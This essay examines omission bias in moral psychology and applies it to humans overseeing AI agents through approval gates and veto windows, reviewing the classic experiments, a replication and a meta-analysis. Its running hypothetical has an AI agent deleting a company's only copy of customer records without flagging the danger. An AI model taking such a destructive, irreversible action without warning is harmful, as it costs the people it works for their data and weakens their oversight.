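# Omission bias and the failure to veto an AI agent's harmful action

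## Approving, vetoing and staying silent

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm by omission as less bad than equal harm by commission, or to prefer it in one's own choices. A *commission* is an action that brings about an outcome. An *omission* is not doing something one could have done, so that an outcome occurs. Someone who releases the handbrake of a parked car, so that it rolls into a fence, wrecks the fence by commission. If someone else is standing beside the open door, sees the car start to roll and doesn't pull the brake, that is an omission. A passer-by across the road who cannot reach the car omits nothing. Psychologists first showed the bias in experiments around 1990. They still disagree about whether it is an error, and some call it the "omission effect" to leave that question open.

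The distinction also arises in a new setting with AI agents, which are programs, built on language models, that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Some of those actions are hard to undo, so the makers often put a person, the *overseer*, in a position to approve or stop them. With an *approval gate*, the agent acts only if the overseer says yes, so silence blocks the action. With a *veto window*, the agent announces an action and carries it out unless the overseer stops it within a set time, so silence lets it through. A *missed veto* occurs when the overseer, knowingly or not, fails to stop a harmful action within that time. With a *standing permission*, the overseer authorizes a whole class of actions in advance, so the agent doesn't have to ask each time.

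An overseer's job is to stop an AI agent's harmful actions. The people who gave her that job may therefore not see her silence as mere inaction, even though a missed veto looks like a typical omission, since she does nothing and harm follows.

### One step on an old scale

Decades before language models, engineers distinguished between a system that waits for a person's approval and one that acts unless a person vetoes it within a set time. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It introduced a ten-level scale of automation that spread well beyond undersea work. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, reprints the scale in Sheridan's 1987 wording.

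At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a set of alternatives, narrows them to a few, and then suggests one. At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the human approves", which is the approval gate. At level 6 it allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", which is the veto window. At level 7 the computer acts and then has to inform the human. At level 8 it informs the human only on request, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

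The approval gate (level 5) and the veto window (level 6) are adjacent on the scale, but silence has opposite effects at the two levels. Up to level 5, the computer takes no action if the human does nothing, whereas from level 6 on it goes ahead. Level 6 is also the last level at which the human can stop the action, because at level 7, as the National Research Council points out, the operator learns what the automation did but cannot influence the decision. A missed veto can therefore happen only at level 6. Silence at an approval gate can also do harm by delaying something urgent, but it never lets the agent's action through.

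Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the whole scale. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) he calls it "mind-limiting", because a single line from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He would measure the two separately and aim for a high degree of both. The gate and the window give his view some support. The agent can be equally capable under either, choosing the action and working out every step alone, and the designs differ only in what happens when nobody answers. He also reports a refinement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and executing. The gate and the window both concern the last stage. The old scale is still good enough for describing what silence does.

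### Agents that ask and agents that go ahead

Both designs were on the market in 2026. According to Anthropic, its programming agent Claude Code has a Manual mode in which it stops for the user's consent before most file edits, shell commands and network access. If a script runs Claude Code unattended in this mode, the program refuses any call that needs approval, unless someone has set up a rule or other software to grant it. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a similar default for agents that companies build inside ChatGPT, under which a human must approve actions that write or change something. The person who builds the agent can change that default.

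Devin, a programming agent from the company Cognition, gives users a short window to veto its plans. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin proposes a plan and waits thirty seconds for feedback before proceeding. Users can change this behaviour in the settings. They can also click "Wait for my approval", which makes Devin wait until they approve the plan.

Google's agent Jules combines a gate with a veto window. It shows the user a plan with an approve button, but if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* tells users "there is no need to babysit". In January 2026, Google added a second agent that criticises every plan due to go ahead without human approval, and *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports 9.5% fewer failed tasks as a result. In both Devin and Jules, the timer applies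 to a plan for a piece of work, so the user has to spot a bad step within the plan before time runs out.

Standing permission may well be more common than either. In Claude Code's acceptEdits mode, the agent can edit files and run the ordinary delete command inside the user's working directory without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and that 62% had either used a mode that skips the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands.

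That August the company stopped making ask-first the default on most of its paid plans, partly because users were approving 97% of the prompts, many of them apparently by reflex. In the new default, auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. This is closer to a standing permission with a machine check than to a veto window, since the user gets no notice or countdown. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but users now get fewer questions, and hopefully more important ones.

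### The deletion case

At a small company, Dana oversees an AI agent that a colleague set up to keep the shared drive in order. The agent lists some folders it will delete to free up space. One of them holds the only copy of the customer records. The agent does not flag this, but anyone who reads the list with a little care can see it. This scenario can end in four ways.

- **A.** The agent works behind an approval gate. Dana reads the request, sees the danger and clicks Approve.
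- **B.** The agent works with a veto window. Dana reads the notice, sees the danger and lets the time run out.
- **C.** The agent works with the same veto window. Dana sees the danger and clicks "Let it run", a button that closes the notice and changes nothing else.
- **D.** The agent works with the same veto window. Dana never opens the notice.

In all four endings, the records are gone, and Dana could have saved them by refusing at the gate or by pressing stop in the window, although in ending D she would have had to open the notice first. The endings differ in whether she acted, what she knew, and what the agent would have done if she had not been there.

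| Ending | Does Dana do anything? | Does she know of the danger? | What happens to the records without her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Clicks Approve at the gate | Yes | Yes | They survive |
| B. Lets the time run out | No | Yes | They are lost |
| C. Clicks "Let it run" | Yes | Yes | They are lost |
| D. Never opens the notice | No | No | They are lost |

Some pairs of endings differ in only one way. Dana makes the same click with the same knowledge in A and C, but the deletion depends on her click only at the gate. C and B differ only in whether she clicks, and B and D differ only in what she knows.

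The most important comparison for someone designing an agent is between the gate (A) and the window (B), but the two cases differ in two ways. At the gate, Dana moves her hand, and the records would have survived without her. Neither is true in the window. If people blame her more for approving than for staying silent, either difference could be the reason, and an experiment that compares only these two endings cannot show which.

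In ending A, Dana has full knowledge of what she is approving, so that the comparison with B and C is fair. A real overseer who approves something disastrous has often not read it, and sometimes did not mean to approve it. In Claude Code, the key combination that normally switches modes approves the plan if it is pressed at the prompt that closes a planning session. Anthropic advises users in its documentation to press Escape first. Dana could lose the records by pressing those keys by mistake.

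The definitions fit some endings better than others. Ending B is an omission on any reading. Ending A is the closest to a commission, though the agent does the deleting and Dana only releases it. In ending C she certainly acts, but it is arguable whether she *brings about* a loss that was coming anyway. Whether ending D is an omission depends on the words "could have done". Dana had every chance to stop the deletion if she ignored a notice on her screen for an hour, but hardly any if she was fetching coffee during a thirty-second window. In the second case, it is a stretch to say that she missed a veto.

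### Judging Dana and being Dana

Omission bias can affect both judgment and choice, and the deletion case raises both. Judgment concerns how wrong other people think Dana was, or how much they blame her, once they know the records are gone. Choice concerns what Dana does while the timer is still running. A finding about one doesn't show whether the bias affects the other. Her manager might judge Dana more harshly for clicking "Let it run" than for doing nothing, yet might have pressed stop without hesitation in her place.

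Omission bias shows up in choices when both options do some harm and a person takes the worse one because it requires no act. In the story so far, a veto does no harm, so the bias gives Dana no reason to stay silent. Suppose instead that the drive is nearly full, and that stopping the clean-up will take the company's order system down for the afternoon. A veto would now do a small harm by commission, and the bias makes Dana more likely to stay silent, even though that would do a large harm by omission.

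Dana's reluctance to act has the opposite effect if the agent needs her approval to proceed. If she does nothing, the company loses an afternoon's orders but keeps its customer records. The same aversion to causing harm by acting can therefore protect the records or help to destroy them, depending on whether the agent needs approval or proceeds unless vetoed.

### "Omission error" in automation research

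Omission bias is different from an "omission error", a term used in research on automation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA on people who work with computerised aids, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, uses both terms for errors that occur when decision aids are imperfect.

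In Skitka's first experiment, eighty students did a simulated flying task, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events needing a response. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

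The experiment measured attention, because any response to one of the six unannounced events, even pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing it. No participant weighed harm from acting against harm from not acting. A later study in the same report also points to attention. Skitka gave seventy students the reliability of a cockpit computer and of the engine gauges side by side, and they tended to go with whichever was more reliable. She concluded that people who follow a wrong instruction have mostly failed to check the gauges, rather than checked them and trusted the computer more.

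In ending B, Dana's silence is an omission but not an omission error, because she notices everything. Ending D comes closer, since she is unaware of the danger, but the agent announced the deletion and she did not look. An omission error in the NASA sense would need a fifth ending, in which Dana opens the notice, skims a list of folders with no warnings beside them, and takes the lack of warnings to mean that all is well.

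## The experiments that first showed the omission bias

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine could prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants named the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who cares only about the child's survival should accept up to 9 deaths in 10,000. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) report that most participants answered well below 9, and that their average limit was about 5. Some would accept no risk at all. A parent with a limit of 5 would turn down a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000, leaving the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of dying from the flu.

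Two variations hint at what bothered people. According to *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2000), a reprint of Ritov and Baron's study, participants were even more reluctant when they learned that the vaccine's deaths would fall within a "risk group", even though the overall risk was the same and no test could show who belonged to the group. They were much less reluctant when they learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway.

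Connolly and Reb (2003) dispute this finding in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*. They attribute it to the way earlier researchers asked the question, and in their own study a clear majority chose to vaccinate when the two risks were balanced. Vaccines are also an imperfect test of omission bias, since people may have other reasons to refuse one.

### The tennis player and the witness

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) mostly used simpler stories, in which a person brings about harm either by acting or by keeping quiet. They ran six experiments. They wanted considered judgments rather than first reactions, so they paid participants by the hour and asked for written reasons.

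In the best-known story, John West is the top player at the Wyncote Tennis Club, though not good enough to turn professional. In the final of the club's tournament, he has to play the professional Ivan Lendl. The winner gets $20,000 and the runner-up $10,000. The finalists have dinner together the night before, and John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the club's house dressing. John thinks that if Ivan eats the dressing, Ivan will probably be up half the night with a stomach ache, and John will have a chance of winning. The waiter asks Ivan whether he wants the house dressing or the Italian.

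In one ending, John recommends the house dressing before Ivan has chosen, and Ivan orders it. In another, Ivan orders the Italian dressing, but changes his mind when John recommends the house dressing. In the omission ending, Ivan chooses the house dressing on his own and John says nothing, knowing that a warning would have stopped him. In all three endings, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins the match. Three more endings are the same, except that Ivan wins anyway.

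Fifty-seven students at the University of Pennsylvania rated John's morality in each ending on a scale from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100 (as immoral as possible in the situation). Thirty-seven rated each silence as less bad than either recommendation, and one did the opposite.

The same students read about a car accident. Peter, a visitor, is driving through a small town when Lyle, a resident, runs a stop sign. Peter brakes too late and hits him. The damage doesn't show who was at fault, and each man blames the other. Ellen, another resident, saw the accident. She knows Lyle, doesn't want him punished, and realises that the police will blame him only if she tells them what happened. She either tells the police that Peter failed to stop or tells them nothing. Thirty-nine of the 57 students rated her silence as less bad than her lie, and none rated it as worse.

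Among the students who made a distinction, the gap averaged 27.6 points on the 100-point scale and ranged from one point, for five students, to 70. If a student justified the gap by saying that the silent person might have meant less harm, the researchers recorded no difference.

They also asked the students to imagine sitting on a jury while Ivan sued John. Thirty-four would have made John pay more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet, and 14 would have made him pay the same.

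Most students explained their ratings by what John had caused. Twenty-six students showed the bias in the tennis story and answered the questions about cause clearly. Of these, 22 said John did more to cause the outcome when he recommended the dressing, and that this was a good reason to judge him more harshly. Of the 15 who showed no bias, nine said he caused it equally in all the endings, and that they had rated him equally for that reason. One student wrote that when John stayed silent, "he just lets it grow", referring to a seed that John hadn't planted.

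### When the intention is plainly the same

Someone who keeps quiet may seem less determined to do harm than someone who speaks up. To remove this difference, Spranca and colleagues made the silent person in Experiment 2 ready to act. John is about to recommend the house dressing when Ivan orders it himself, so John says nothing. Ellen is about to lie to the police when she hears two officers agree that Peter failed to stop, so she doesn't need to.

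In each story, 33 of 36 participants said the intention was the same in both endings. In John's story, ten of the 33 still called him more immoral when he recommended the dressing. In Ellen's story, five of the 33 called her more immoral when she lied. Nobody thought the silence was worse. Of the 35 people who judged the intentions equal in at least one story, 12 showed the bias.

That is about a third, compared with about two thirds in Experiment 1. Some participants in that experiment may have doubted the silent John's resolve without writing it down. But the researchers had also left out how the stories ended and replaced the rating scale with a direct question, so the cause of the drop is unclear. One participant found John equally immoral in both endings but thought he had "less blood on his hands" when he kept quiet.

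### Runaway trains and risky treatments

The same 36 people also read about Sam, a mechanic alone in a train yard's switching station. A train has started to roll down track 1, and Sam can switch it to track 2. Men with jackhammers are working at the bottom of both tracks and probably won't hear it coming. Participants ranked four versions of the story, in which Sam either switches the train or leaves it, and either two or three men end up in its path.

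Of the 32 people who gave usable answers, 21 thought it worse to send the train towards three men than to leave it heading for three, and none thought the opposite. When two men ended up in danger, ten people ranked the switch higher and nine ranked it lower. Acting therefore lowered people's rating of Sam more when it did harm than it raised their rating when it helped. If people had read a stronger intention into any action, they should have given him extra credit for saving a man as readily as extra blame for endangering one. Baron and Ritov later pointed out that intention could still explain the result, because steering a train towards the larger group can look like a deliberate attempt to endanger someone.

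Two participants ranked diverting a train from three men toward two as worse than leaving it on course. They gave more weight to avoiding the action than to keeping one more man safe.

The 48 participants in Experiment 4 imagined deciding whether a patient should have a medical procedure. The patient had an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. The procedure would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Participants rated both options from −100 to 100, first as the physician, then as the patient, then as a health official deciding for many patients. They also rated three cases with the percentages swapped, so that the procedure carried the 20% risk.

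In the physician's role, they rated the 15% option 53 on average when it meant treating and 63 when it meant doing nothing. They rated the 20% option −52 when it meant treating and −38 when it meant doing nothing. Inaction scored higher at both levels of risk, and its lead averaged 16 points across all the cases.

An advantage of that size rarely changed which option participants preferred. They preferred doing nothing in 19 of the 144 comparisons (13%) where it was the riskier option, and treating in 3 of the 144 (2%) where treating was riskier. The imbalance is real, but its small size is hard to reconcile with the vaccination study. Someone who accepts a vaccine only if it is half as dangerous as the flu should also refuse a 15% risk in place of a 20% one, and very few people did. Part of the reluctance in the vaccination study may come from asking people to name the highest risk they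 would accept.

### One feature at a time

An omission usually differs from a commission in several ways at once. The person doesn't move, something else visibly causes the damage, and the damage would have happened even if the person had been absent. In Experiments 5 and 6, Spranca and colleagues tested which of these differences mattered. They wrote seven stories, each built around one feature, and cast the participant as the wrongdoer.

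Experiment 5 included two endings to a story that differed in whether the customer moved to take the money. In one, a cashier mistakenly credits $100 to a customer's account, and the customer says nothing. In the other, the cashier puts the $100 on the counter and the customer picks it up. Twelve of the 27 participants thought it worse to pick up the money. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of movement, since some of them noted that the shop could more easily discover a mistaken credit.

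One scenario varied whether the harm had another cause. An angry man makes his neighbour's parked car roll down a hill, either by pushing it or, because its brakes are faulty, by moving a rock out of its path. Nine of the 27 participants thought pushing the car was worse than moving the rock. In a third version, the brakes are again faulty and the man does not use a rock to stop the car. Eighteen thought moving a rock away was worse than not using one.

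*Absence.* A soldier wants to avoid a difficult mission, so he keeps a radio message from getting through. In two endings he does nothing, either leaving an antenna that already points the wrong way or staying where his body blocks it. In the other two he acts, either stepping away from an antenna that works only while he stands beside it or turning a working antenna the wrong way. If he had never been there, the message would have got through only in the endings where he blocks the antenna or turns it. Fourteen of the 27 participants thought blocking the antenna was worse than leaving it, and 14 thought turning it was worse than stepping away.

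Keeping still is not always a good excuse. The soldier who blocks the antenna and the soldier who leaves a badly aimed antenna alone both do nothing, but half of the participants judged the first more harshly because the harm depended on his being there.

The other four stories mattered less. One was about whether bystanders could see a shopper take someone else's change, and another was about whether a second witness also misled the police about an accident. The remaining two varied how many ways an official could sabotage a prosecution and whether a student could repeat a method of cheating.

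In Experiment 6, 32 new participants read the same stories, compared the endings directly and marked each feature on a list as morally irrelevant or as making one ending worse. The researchers excluded 12 people who found all the endings equal or gave extraneous reasons for telling them apart. The table shows how many people in each experiment judged the endings differently, in the direction the researchers expected, when the named feature was the main difference. Where an entry has two figures, each is for a different pair of endings.

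| Feature that differed | Experiment 5 (of 27) | Experiment 6 (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the harm would have happened in the person's absence | 14 and 14 | 7 and 7 |
| Physical movement | 12 | 5 |
| Another cause | 9 | 4 |
| Whether the person could repeat the act | 9 | 2 |
| Number of ways to do the harm | 5 and 9 | 1 and 0 |
| Whether others could detect it | 4 | 1 |
| Whether another witness did the same | 4 and 3 | 1 and 1 |

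In Experiment 6, absence was the only feature with a statistically reliable effect on its own. That column includes only the 20 people who were willing to draw distinctions at all, so the 7 people counted there are 7 of all 32 participants.

Judgments differed much more when several features changed together. Fifteen of the 20 thought it worse to move the rock than to fail to use one. When asked what made the difference, 15 marked movement, 12 marked the fact that the car would have rolled anyway in the man's absence, and 12 marked whether he would have behaved the same way if he hadn't known he could prevent the harm. The researchers had added this last feature to the list, and no story tested it alone.

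### The features in the deletion case

None of the six experiments involved a machine or a veto, so applying them to Dana yields a prediction, not a finding.

Dana clicks a button in endings A and C and stays still in B and D. A click is a very small movement, but so is picking up money from a counter.

In all four endings, the agent picks the folders and deletes them, so Dana is not the only cause. This should make people judge her less harshly, even in ending A, than if she had deleted the records herself. The faulty-brakes case is the closest match to the choice between a gate and a window. Clicking Approve is like moving the rock out of the car's path, and letting the time run out is like failing to put a rock there. Most participants thought moving the rock was worse, which suggests that they would judge A more harshly than B.

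If Dana had been absent, the records would have survived in A and been lost in B, C and D. This should count in her favor in ending C, where she clicks but the deletion doesn't depend on it. However, "absent" could mean that Dana is away from her desk, in which case the agent goes ahead, or that the company has no overseer at all, in which case it might never have given the agent access to the shared drive. People who have the second meaning in mind may feel that her presence helped cause the loss, much as the soldier's did when he stood in front of the antenna.

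The feature that Spranca and colleagues added in Experiment 6 also favours Dana in ending B. If she hadn't known she could save the records, she would still have sat there.

Ending B therefore has every feature that made participants lenient: Dana doesn't move, the agent does the damage, and the result would have been the same if she had been absent or had known nothing. Of the three endings in which she sees the danger, people would probably judge A most harshly and B least harshly, with C in between. The experiments provide little evidence about ending D, because the people in nearly all the stories knew what was going to happen. The results also suggest that people wouldn't judge Dana much more leniently if a colleague had received and ignored the same notice, or if nobody could tell that she had read it.

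Her silence in B changes things, whereas silence usually leaves them as they are. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron tested whether people still prefer inaction in scenarios where a change occurs unless someone acts, which is how a veto window works. Participants did, and they still reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that came from acting.

Dana's job is a better reason to doubt the prediction. Dana is there to stop harmful deletions, whereas John and Ellen had no duty to protect anyone. In Experiment 6, a witness let the police charge the wrong driver, and nine of the 20 participants thought it relevant that the police, not the witness, were responsible. In the deletion case, Dana is responsible. Spranca and colleagues also mention participants who favoured treatment because doing something seemed better than waiting passively for an epidemic. They suggest that this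 intuition might prevail in situations where people expect action, and an overseer's job seems to be one.

Her motive differs too. John wants Ivan to fall ill, and the angry man wants the car to roll. Dana may have let the time run out because she was tired or assumed a backup existed. If so, people may judge her less harshly in every ending, and the gap between their judgments of the endings could be larger or smaller than in the stories.

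### Why the authors call it a bias

Spranca and colleagues agree that harmful omissions are usually less bad than harmful commissions. People often fail to act because they don't know what will happen, and someone who goes to the trouble of doing harm probably wants it more. But in the stories, the character's knowledge and motive are the same whether he acts or not, and the difference in effort is trivial. They argue that what should count then is whether another choice would have led to a different outcome. By that test, John is as responsible when he keeps quiet as when he speaks, since a warning would have spared Ivan.

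They think people who still see a difference are applying a useful rule where the reasons for it don't apply. They compare this to a student who learns that the area of a parallelogram is base times height and then applies that formula to a trapezoid. They also suspect self-interest, because people who are responsible only for the harm they cause by acting needn't worry about the help they fail to give.

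Spranca and colleagues use "bias" to mean a way of thinking that prevents people from achieving their goals, including the goal of helping others. Someone can therefore be biased without admitting it, even after careful reflection. Calling the distinction between acts and omissions a bias assumes that it has no moral weight of its own, which many philosophers dispute. Spranca and colleagues concede that people might judge better overall by always honouring the distinction, though they can't think of a plausible reason why. They also note that most participants in most of the experiments didn't distinguish between acts and omissions.

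The researchers recruited small samples around one university, with 27 to 58 people per experiment before exclusions. Participants also saw the different endings side by side. Spranca and colleagues chose this layout to make clear that the intentions were equal, since people who read only the commission would probably assume a stronger wish to do harm. But seeing nearly identical endings together may also prompt people to look for a difference, and Dana's manager would see only the ending that happened. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, later gave each participant just one ending of each story, and people still judged the commissions more harshly.

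## How large the effect is

The experiment that gave each person only one ending is also the best single measurement of the bias. Jamison and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data, so they could not choose an analysis afterwards to suit the results. They recruited 313 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read the tennis story with one of its six endings, chosen at random, and then the car accident story with one of four endings, in which Ellen either lies or says nothing and the police fine either Peter or Lyle. Participants had to answer five comprehension questions correctly before they could go on to the ratings.

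Participants rated the immorality of what John or Ellen did from 0 to 100, with 100 as the worst possible in the situation. These were the averages:

| Story and outcome | Acting | Silence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis, John wins | 77.7 | 64.3 | 13.4 |
| Tennis, Ivan wins anyway | 78.9 | 70.2 | 8.7 |
| Accident, police fine Peter | 79.8 | 73.4 | 6.4 |
| Accident, police fine Lyle | 75.0 | 57.2 | 17.8 |

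Across all outcomes, participants rated acting about 11 points worse than silence in the tennis story and about 12 points worse in the accident. Ratings varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of about 25 points. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives an effect size (*d*) of 0.45 for the tennis story and 0.47 for the accident.

Participants also said how much money the victim should receive in compensation, which the researchers treated as a measure of responsibility. On this measure, *d* was 0.53 for the tennis story and 0.40 for the accident. People could name any sum, and their answers varied so much that the researchers analysed the logarithms. In the endings where John won, the average logarithm corresponds to roughly $1,450 if he had recommended the dressing and $200 if he had kept quiet, a sevenfold gap that is only about half a standard deviation on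 the log scale.

How John acted seems to have mattered too. Compared with silence, recommending the house dressing before Ivan had chosen raised the immorality rating by a *d* of 0.30, and talking Ivan out of the Italian dressing raised it by 0.60. In the second case Ivan was safe until John spoke, much as the customer records are safe at an approval gate until Dana clicks. The two kinds of recommendation differed by 0.28. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.55 (roughly, the range of values that fit the data), so the true difference could be close to zero.

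### One ending at a time

In the original experiment every student saw all the endings, and critics suspected that this design produced the effect. The design does make an effect easier to detect, because when one person rates two endings, her general severity cancels out of the comparison. With separate groups, one participant's 60 may express as much disapproval as another's 80, and this variation makes the effect harder to detect.

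Jamison and colleagues put the original effects at 1.21 for the tennis story and 1.46 for the accident. These figures measure how consistently the students leaned one way, not how far apart their ratings were, so they are not evidence that the effect collapsed in the replication. The 1991 article did not report means and standard deviations, so the figures had to come from the counts of students who rated acting as worse than silence, the same or better. Scoring those students 1, 0 and −1 and dividing the average score by its spread gives exactly 1.21 and 1.46. A student who saw a gap of one point therefore counts as much as one who saw a gap of 70.

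Comparing points on the scale is fairer. The original gap averaged 27.6 points among students who made a distinction, or roughly 18 if the third or so who made none are counted as zero. The gap in the replication was 11 or 12 points, which is smaller, but not drastically smaller.

When separate groups judge the act and the omission, participants can draw their own conclusions about what the character wanted, which Spranca and colleagues had wanted to avoid. In the replication, people who read that Ellen lied thought she intended more harm than did people who read that she kept quiet (*d* = 0.58). For John, the difference was 0.28. Some of the extra condemnation for acting may therefore be a reasonable response to what looks like a worse motive.

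Differences in perceived intent probably don't explain a large part of the effect. Ratings of intent and immorality correlated weakly, at 0.27 in the tennis story and 0.16 in the accident, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Multiplying each correlation by the matching difference in intent gives a rough estimate of how much of the effect intent could explain, which is less than 0.1 in both stories. However, one question on a seven-point scale is a crude measure of intent, so the true share could be larger.

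The researchers also reported that acting seemed more causal than silence, with a *d* of 0.27 in the tennis story and 0.21 in the accident. But they asked whether the character *understood* that the behaviour would affect the victim, which is closer to foresight than to causation. In the tennis story, the answers correlated at 0.77 with the answers about intent. The result is therefore weak support for the explanation the students gave in 1991, that John causes more by speaking.

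The tennis story gives the cleaner figure because all participants read it first. By the time they reached Ellen, they had already judged somebody for speaking up or keeping quiet. In the accident story, lying scored 18 points worse than silence when the police fined Lyle, the guilty driver, but only 6 points worse when they fined Peter. The difference between those gaps is barely statistically significant, and the tennis story tends in the opposite direction, so it may be chance. If it isn't, it matters for Dana, because people mostly ask about a missed veto after the harm has happened.

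FORRT, a group that promotes open research practices, keeps an atlas of replications, and its entry for Spranca and colleagues lists only this replication, which it counts as a success. A related effect, people's tendency to judge indirect harm less harshly than direct harm, also shrank when it was retested. Its *d* fell from 0.70 to about 0.46 when Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated an older study in Hong Kong and the United States for *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*.

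### Twenty-one samples together

Two scenarios, one about a tennis player and one about a witness, are a narrow base for a general claim. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average was *g* = 0.45, where *g* is *d* with a correction for small samples. The 95% interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77, so the average effect could be barely noticeable or quite large. Because the interval is so wide, the close match with the replication is partly luck.

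The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) had already argued in *The omission strategy* for treating the two separately, because they may have different explanations. Wanting to avoid regret may explain why someone stays passive, but not why she condemns a stranger's lie more than a stranger's silence. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020) likewise list the preference for inaction and the milder judgment of harmful inaction as separate effects in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*. At least one laboratory experiment, *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* (2017), found no omission effect in people's choices.

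An earlier version of the meta-analysis, presented by Yeung, Yay and Feldman on a 2020 conference poster titled *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, reported a much larger effect of *g* = 0.80. Yeung's abstract for it adds an interval from 0.52 to 1.09 and an alternative estimate of 0.74 from a more elaborate statistical model. The 2020 and 2022 versions both drew on 21 samples from 13 articles, but the poster's statistics imply 26 effects, compared with 49 in 2022. My guess is that the additional effects may have pulled the average down, especially if many of them concerned decisions. The estimate nearly halved while the number of articles stayed the same, so it depends heavily on which results the analysts extract and how they model them. Summaries from that period overstate the effect by the later standard. When Feldman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a recent meta-analysis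 had found strong effects, they meant the unpublished version.

The studies' results also vary far more than chance would explain. In the 2020 version, sampling error could explain only about 6% of the variation, and Yeung and colleagues noted that some studies showed almost no effect or even the opposite one. The published interval for the average of 21 samples is so wide that the effect must vary between samples with a standard deviation of something like 0.6 or 0.7. If so, about a quarter of comparable situations would show no omission bias, or a reverse one. This estimate is rough because several effects come from the same article, but it is a better guide to a new situation than the average alone.

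Publication bias may also inflate the estimate, because journals prefer studies that find an effect. Signs of this bias include small studies with larger effects than big ones, or a cluster of results just inside the threshold for significance. In 2022, Yeung and colleagues ran tests that gave mixed results, with some sign of bias, and the effect remained after most of the corrections. Such tests are unreliable when the underlying effects vary as much as they do here. According to the poster, the team also had to leave out many studies because their reports did not include enough statistics.

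With so few samples, it is hard to tell what makes the effect larger or smaller. The 2022 analysis found signs that it depends on the study design, the person's role responsibility, whether participants take their own perspective or another's, and the type of outcome. These signs appeared only after the team compensated for low statistical power, and different models gave different results.

According to the poster, the effect was medium-sized when separate groups read the endings and larger when the same people read both. Yeung and colleagues also ran MetaForest, a program that grows many decision trees to predict a study's effect from its features and ranks the features by how much they improve the prediction. Study design ranked first and responsibility second. In one of their two conventional models, the omission effect was stronger when the person had no clear responsibility for the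 victim, but the other showed no reliable difference. If responsibility does narrow the gap, people should judge Dana's approval and her silence more similarly than they would a bystander's.

### What 0.45 looks like

Suppose two strangers read the same story with different endings, one in which someone does harm by acting and one in which that person does harm by staying silent. If ratings of the two endings follow bell curves with the same spread, the difference between the strangers' ratings averages *d* standard deviations and has a spread of √2 standard deviations. The chance that the harmful act gets the harsher rating is then Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

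At *d* = 0.45 this comes to about 62%, compared with 50% by chance. It is 54% at the lower end of the published interval (0.14) and 71% at the upper end (0.77). These percentages are approximate because real ratings bunch towards the top of a scale that stops at 100.

It doesn't follow that 62% of people have the bias. The average gap would be 12 points if everybody added 12 points for acting, but also if a third of people added 36 and the rest added nothing. An experiment with separate groups can't distinguish these patterns, because nobody rates both endings. The students in 1991 did rate both, and they differed a lot. A few people may have the opposite bias, and the average wouldn't show that either.

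### The dispute over vaccination

The most serious criticism of omission bias comes from Connolly and Reb and concerns the choices people make. They reject both the "omission" and the "bias" in the name. In their study, a clear majority of both the 103 students and the 192 other adults favored vaccinating when the risks were equal, whereas people with an omission bias would have refused.

Connolly and Reb objected to Ritov and Baron's asking people for the highest risk they would tolerate. As Jamison and colleagues summarise the objection, this question makes people do a complicated weighing of one probability against another, when a choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be easier to answer and probably more accurate. People with inflexible beliefs about life and death may also refuse to consider any option that carries a risk of death. In two further experiments, Connolly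 and Reb showed how such measures could make it appear that a majority opposed vaccination.

Connolly and Reb found that intentions followed the regret people expected to feel if things went badly. This led some people to vaccinate and others to refuse, and in follow-up studies few respondents mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choice. Connolly and Reb also argue that even if people were generally reluctant to vaccinate, nobody had shown this to be an error. That objection seems fair, because a parent who expects to feel much worse after one kind of death than another has at least some reason to take that into account, although the child has no reason to care about the difference.

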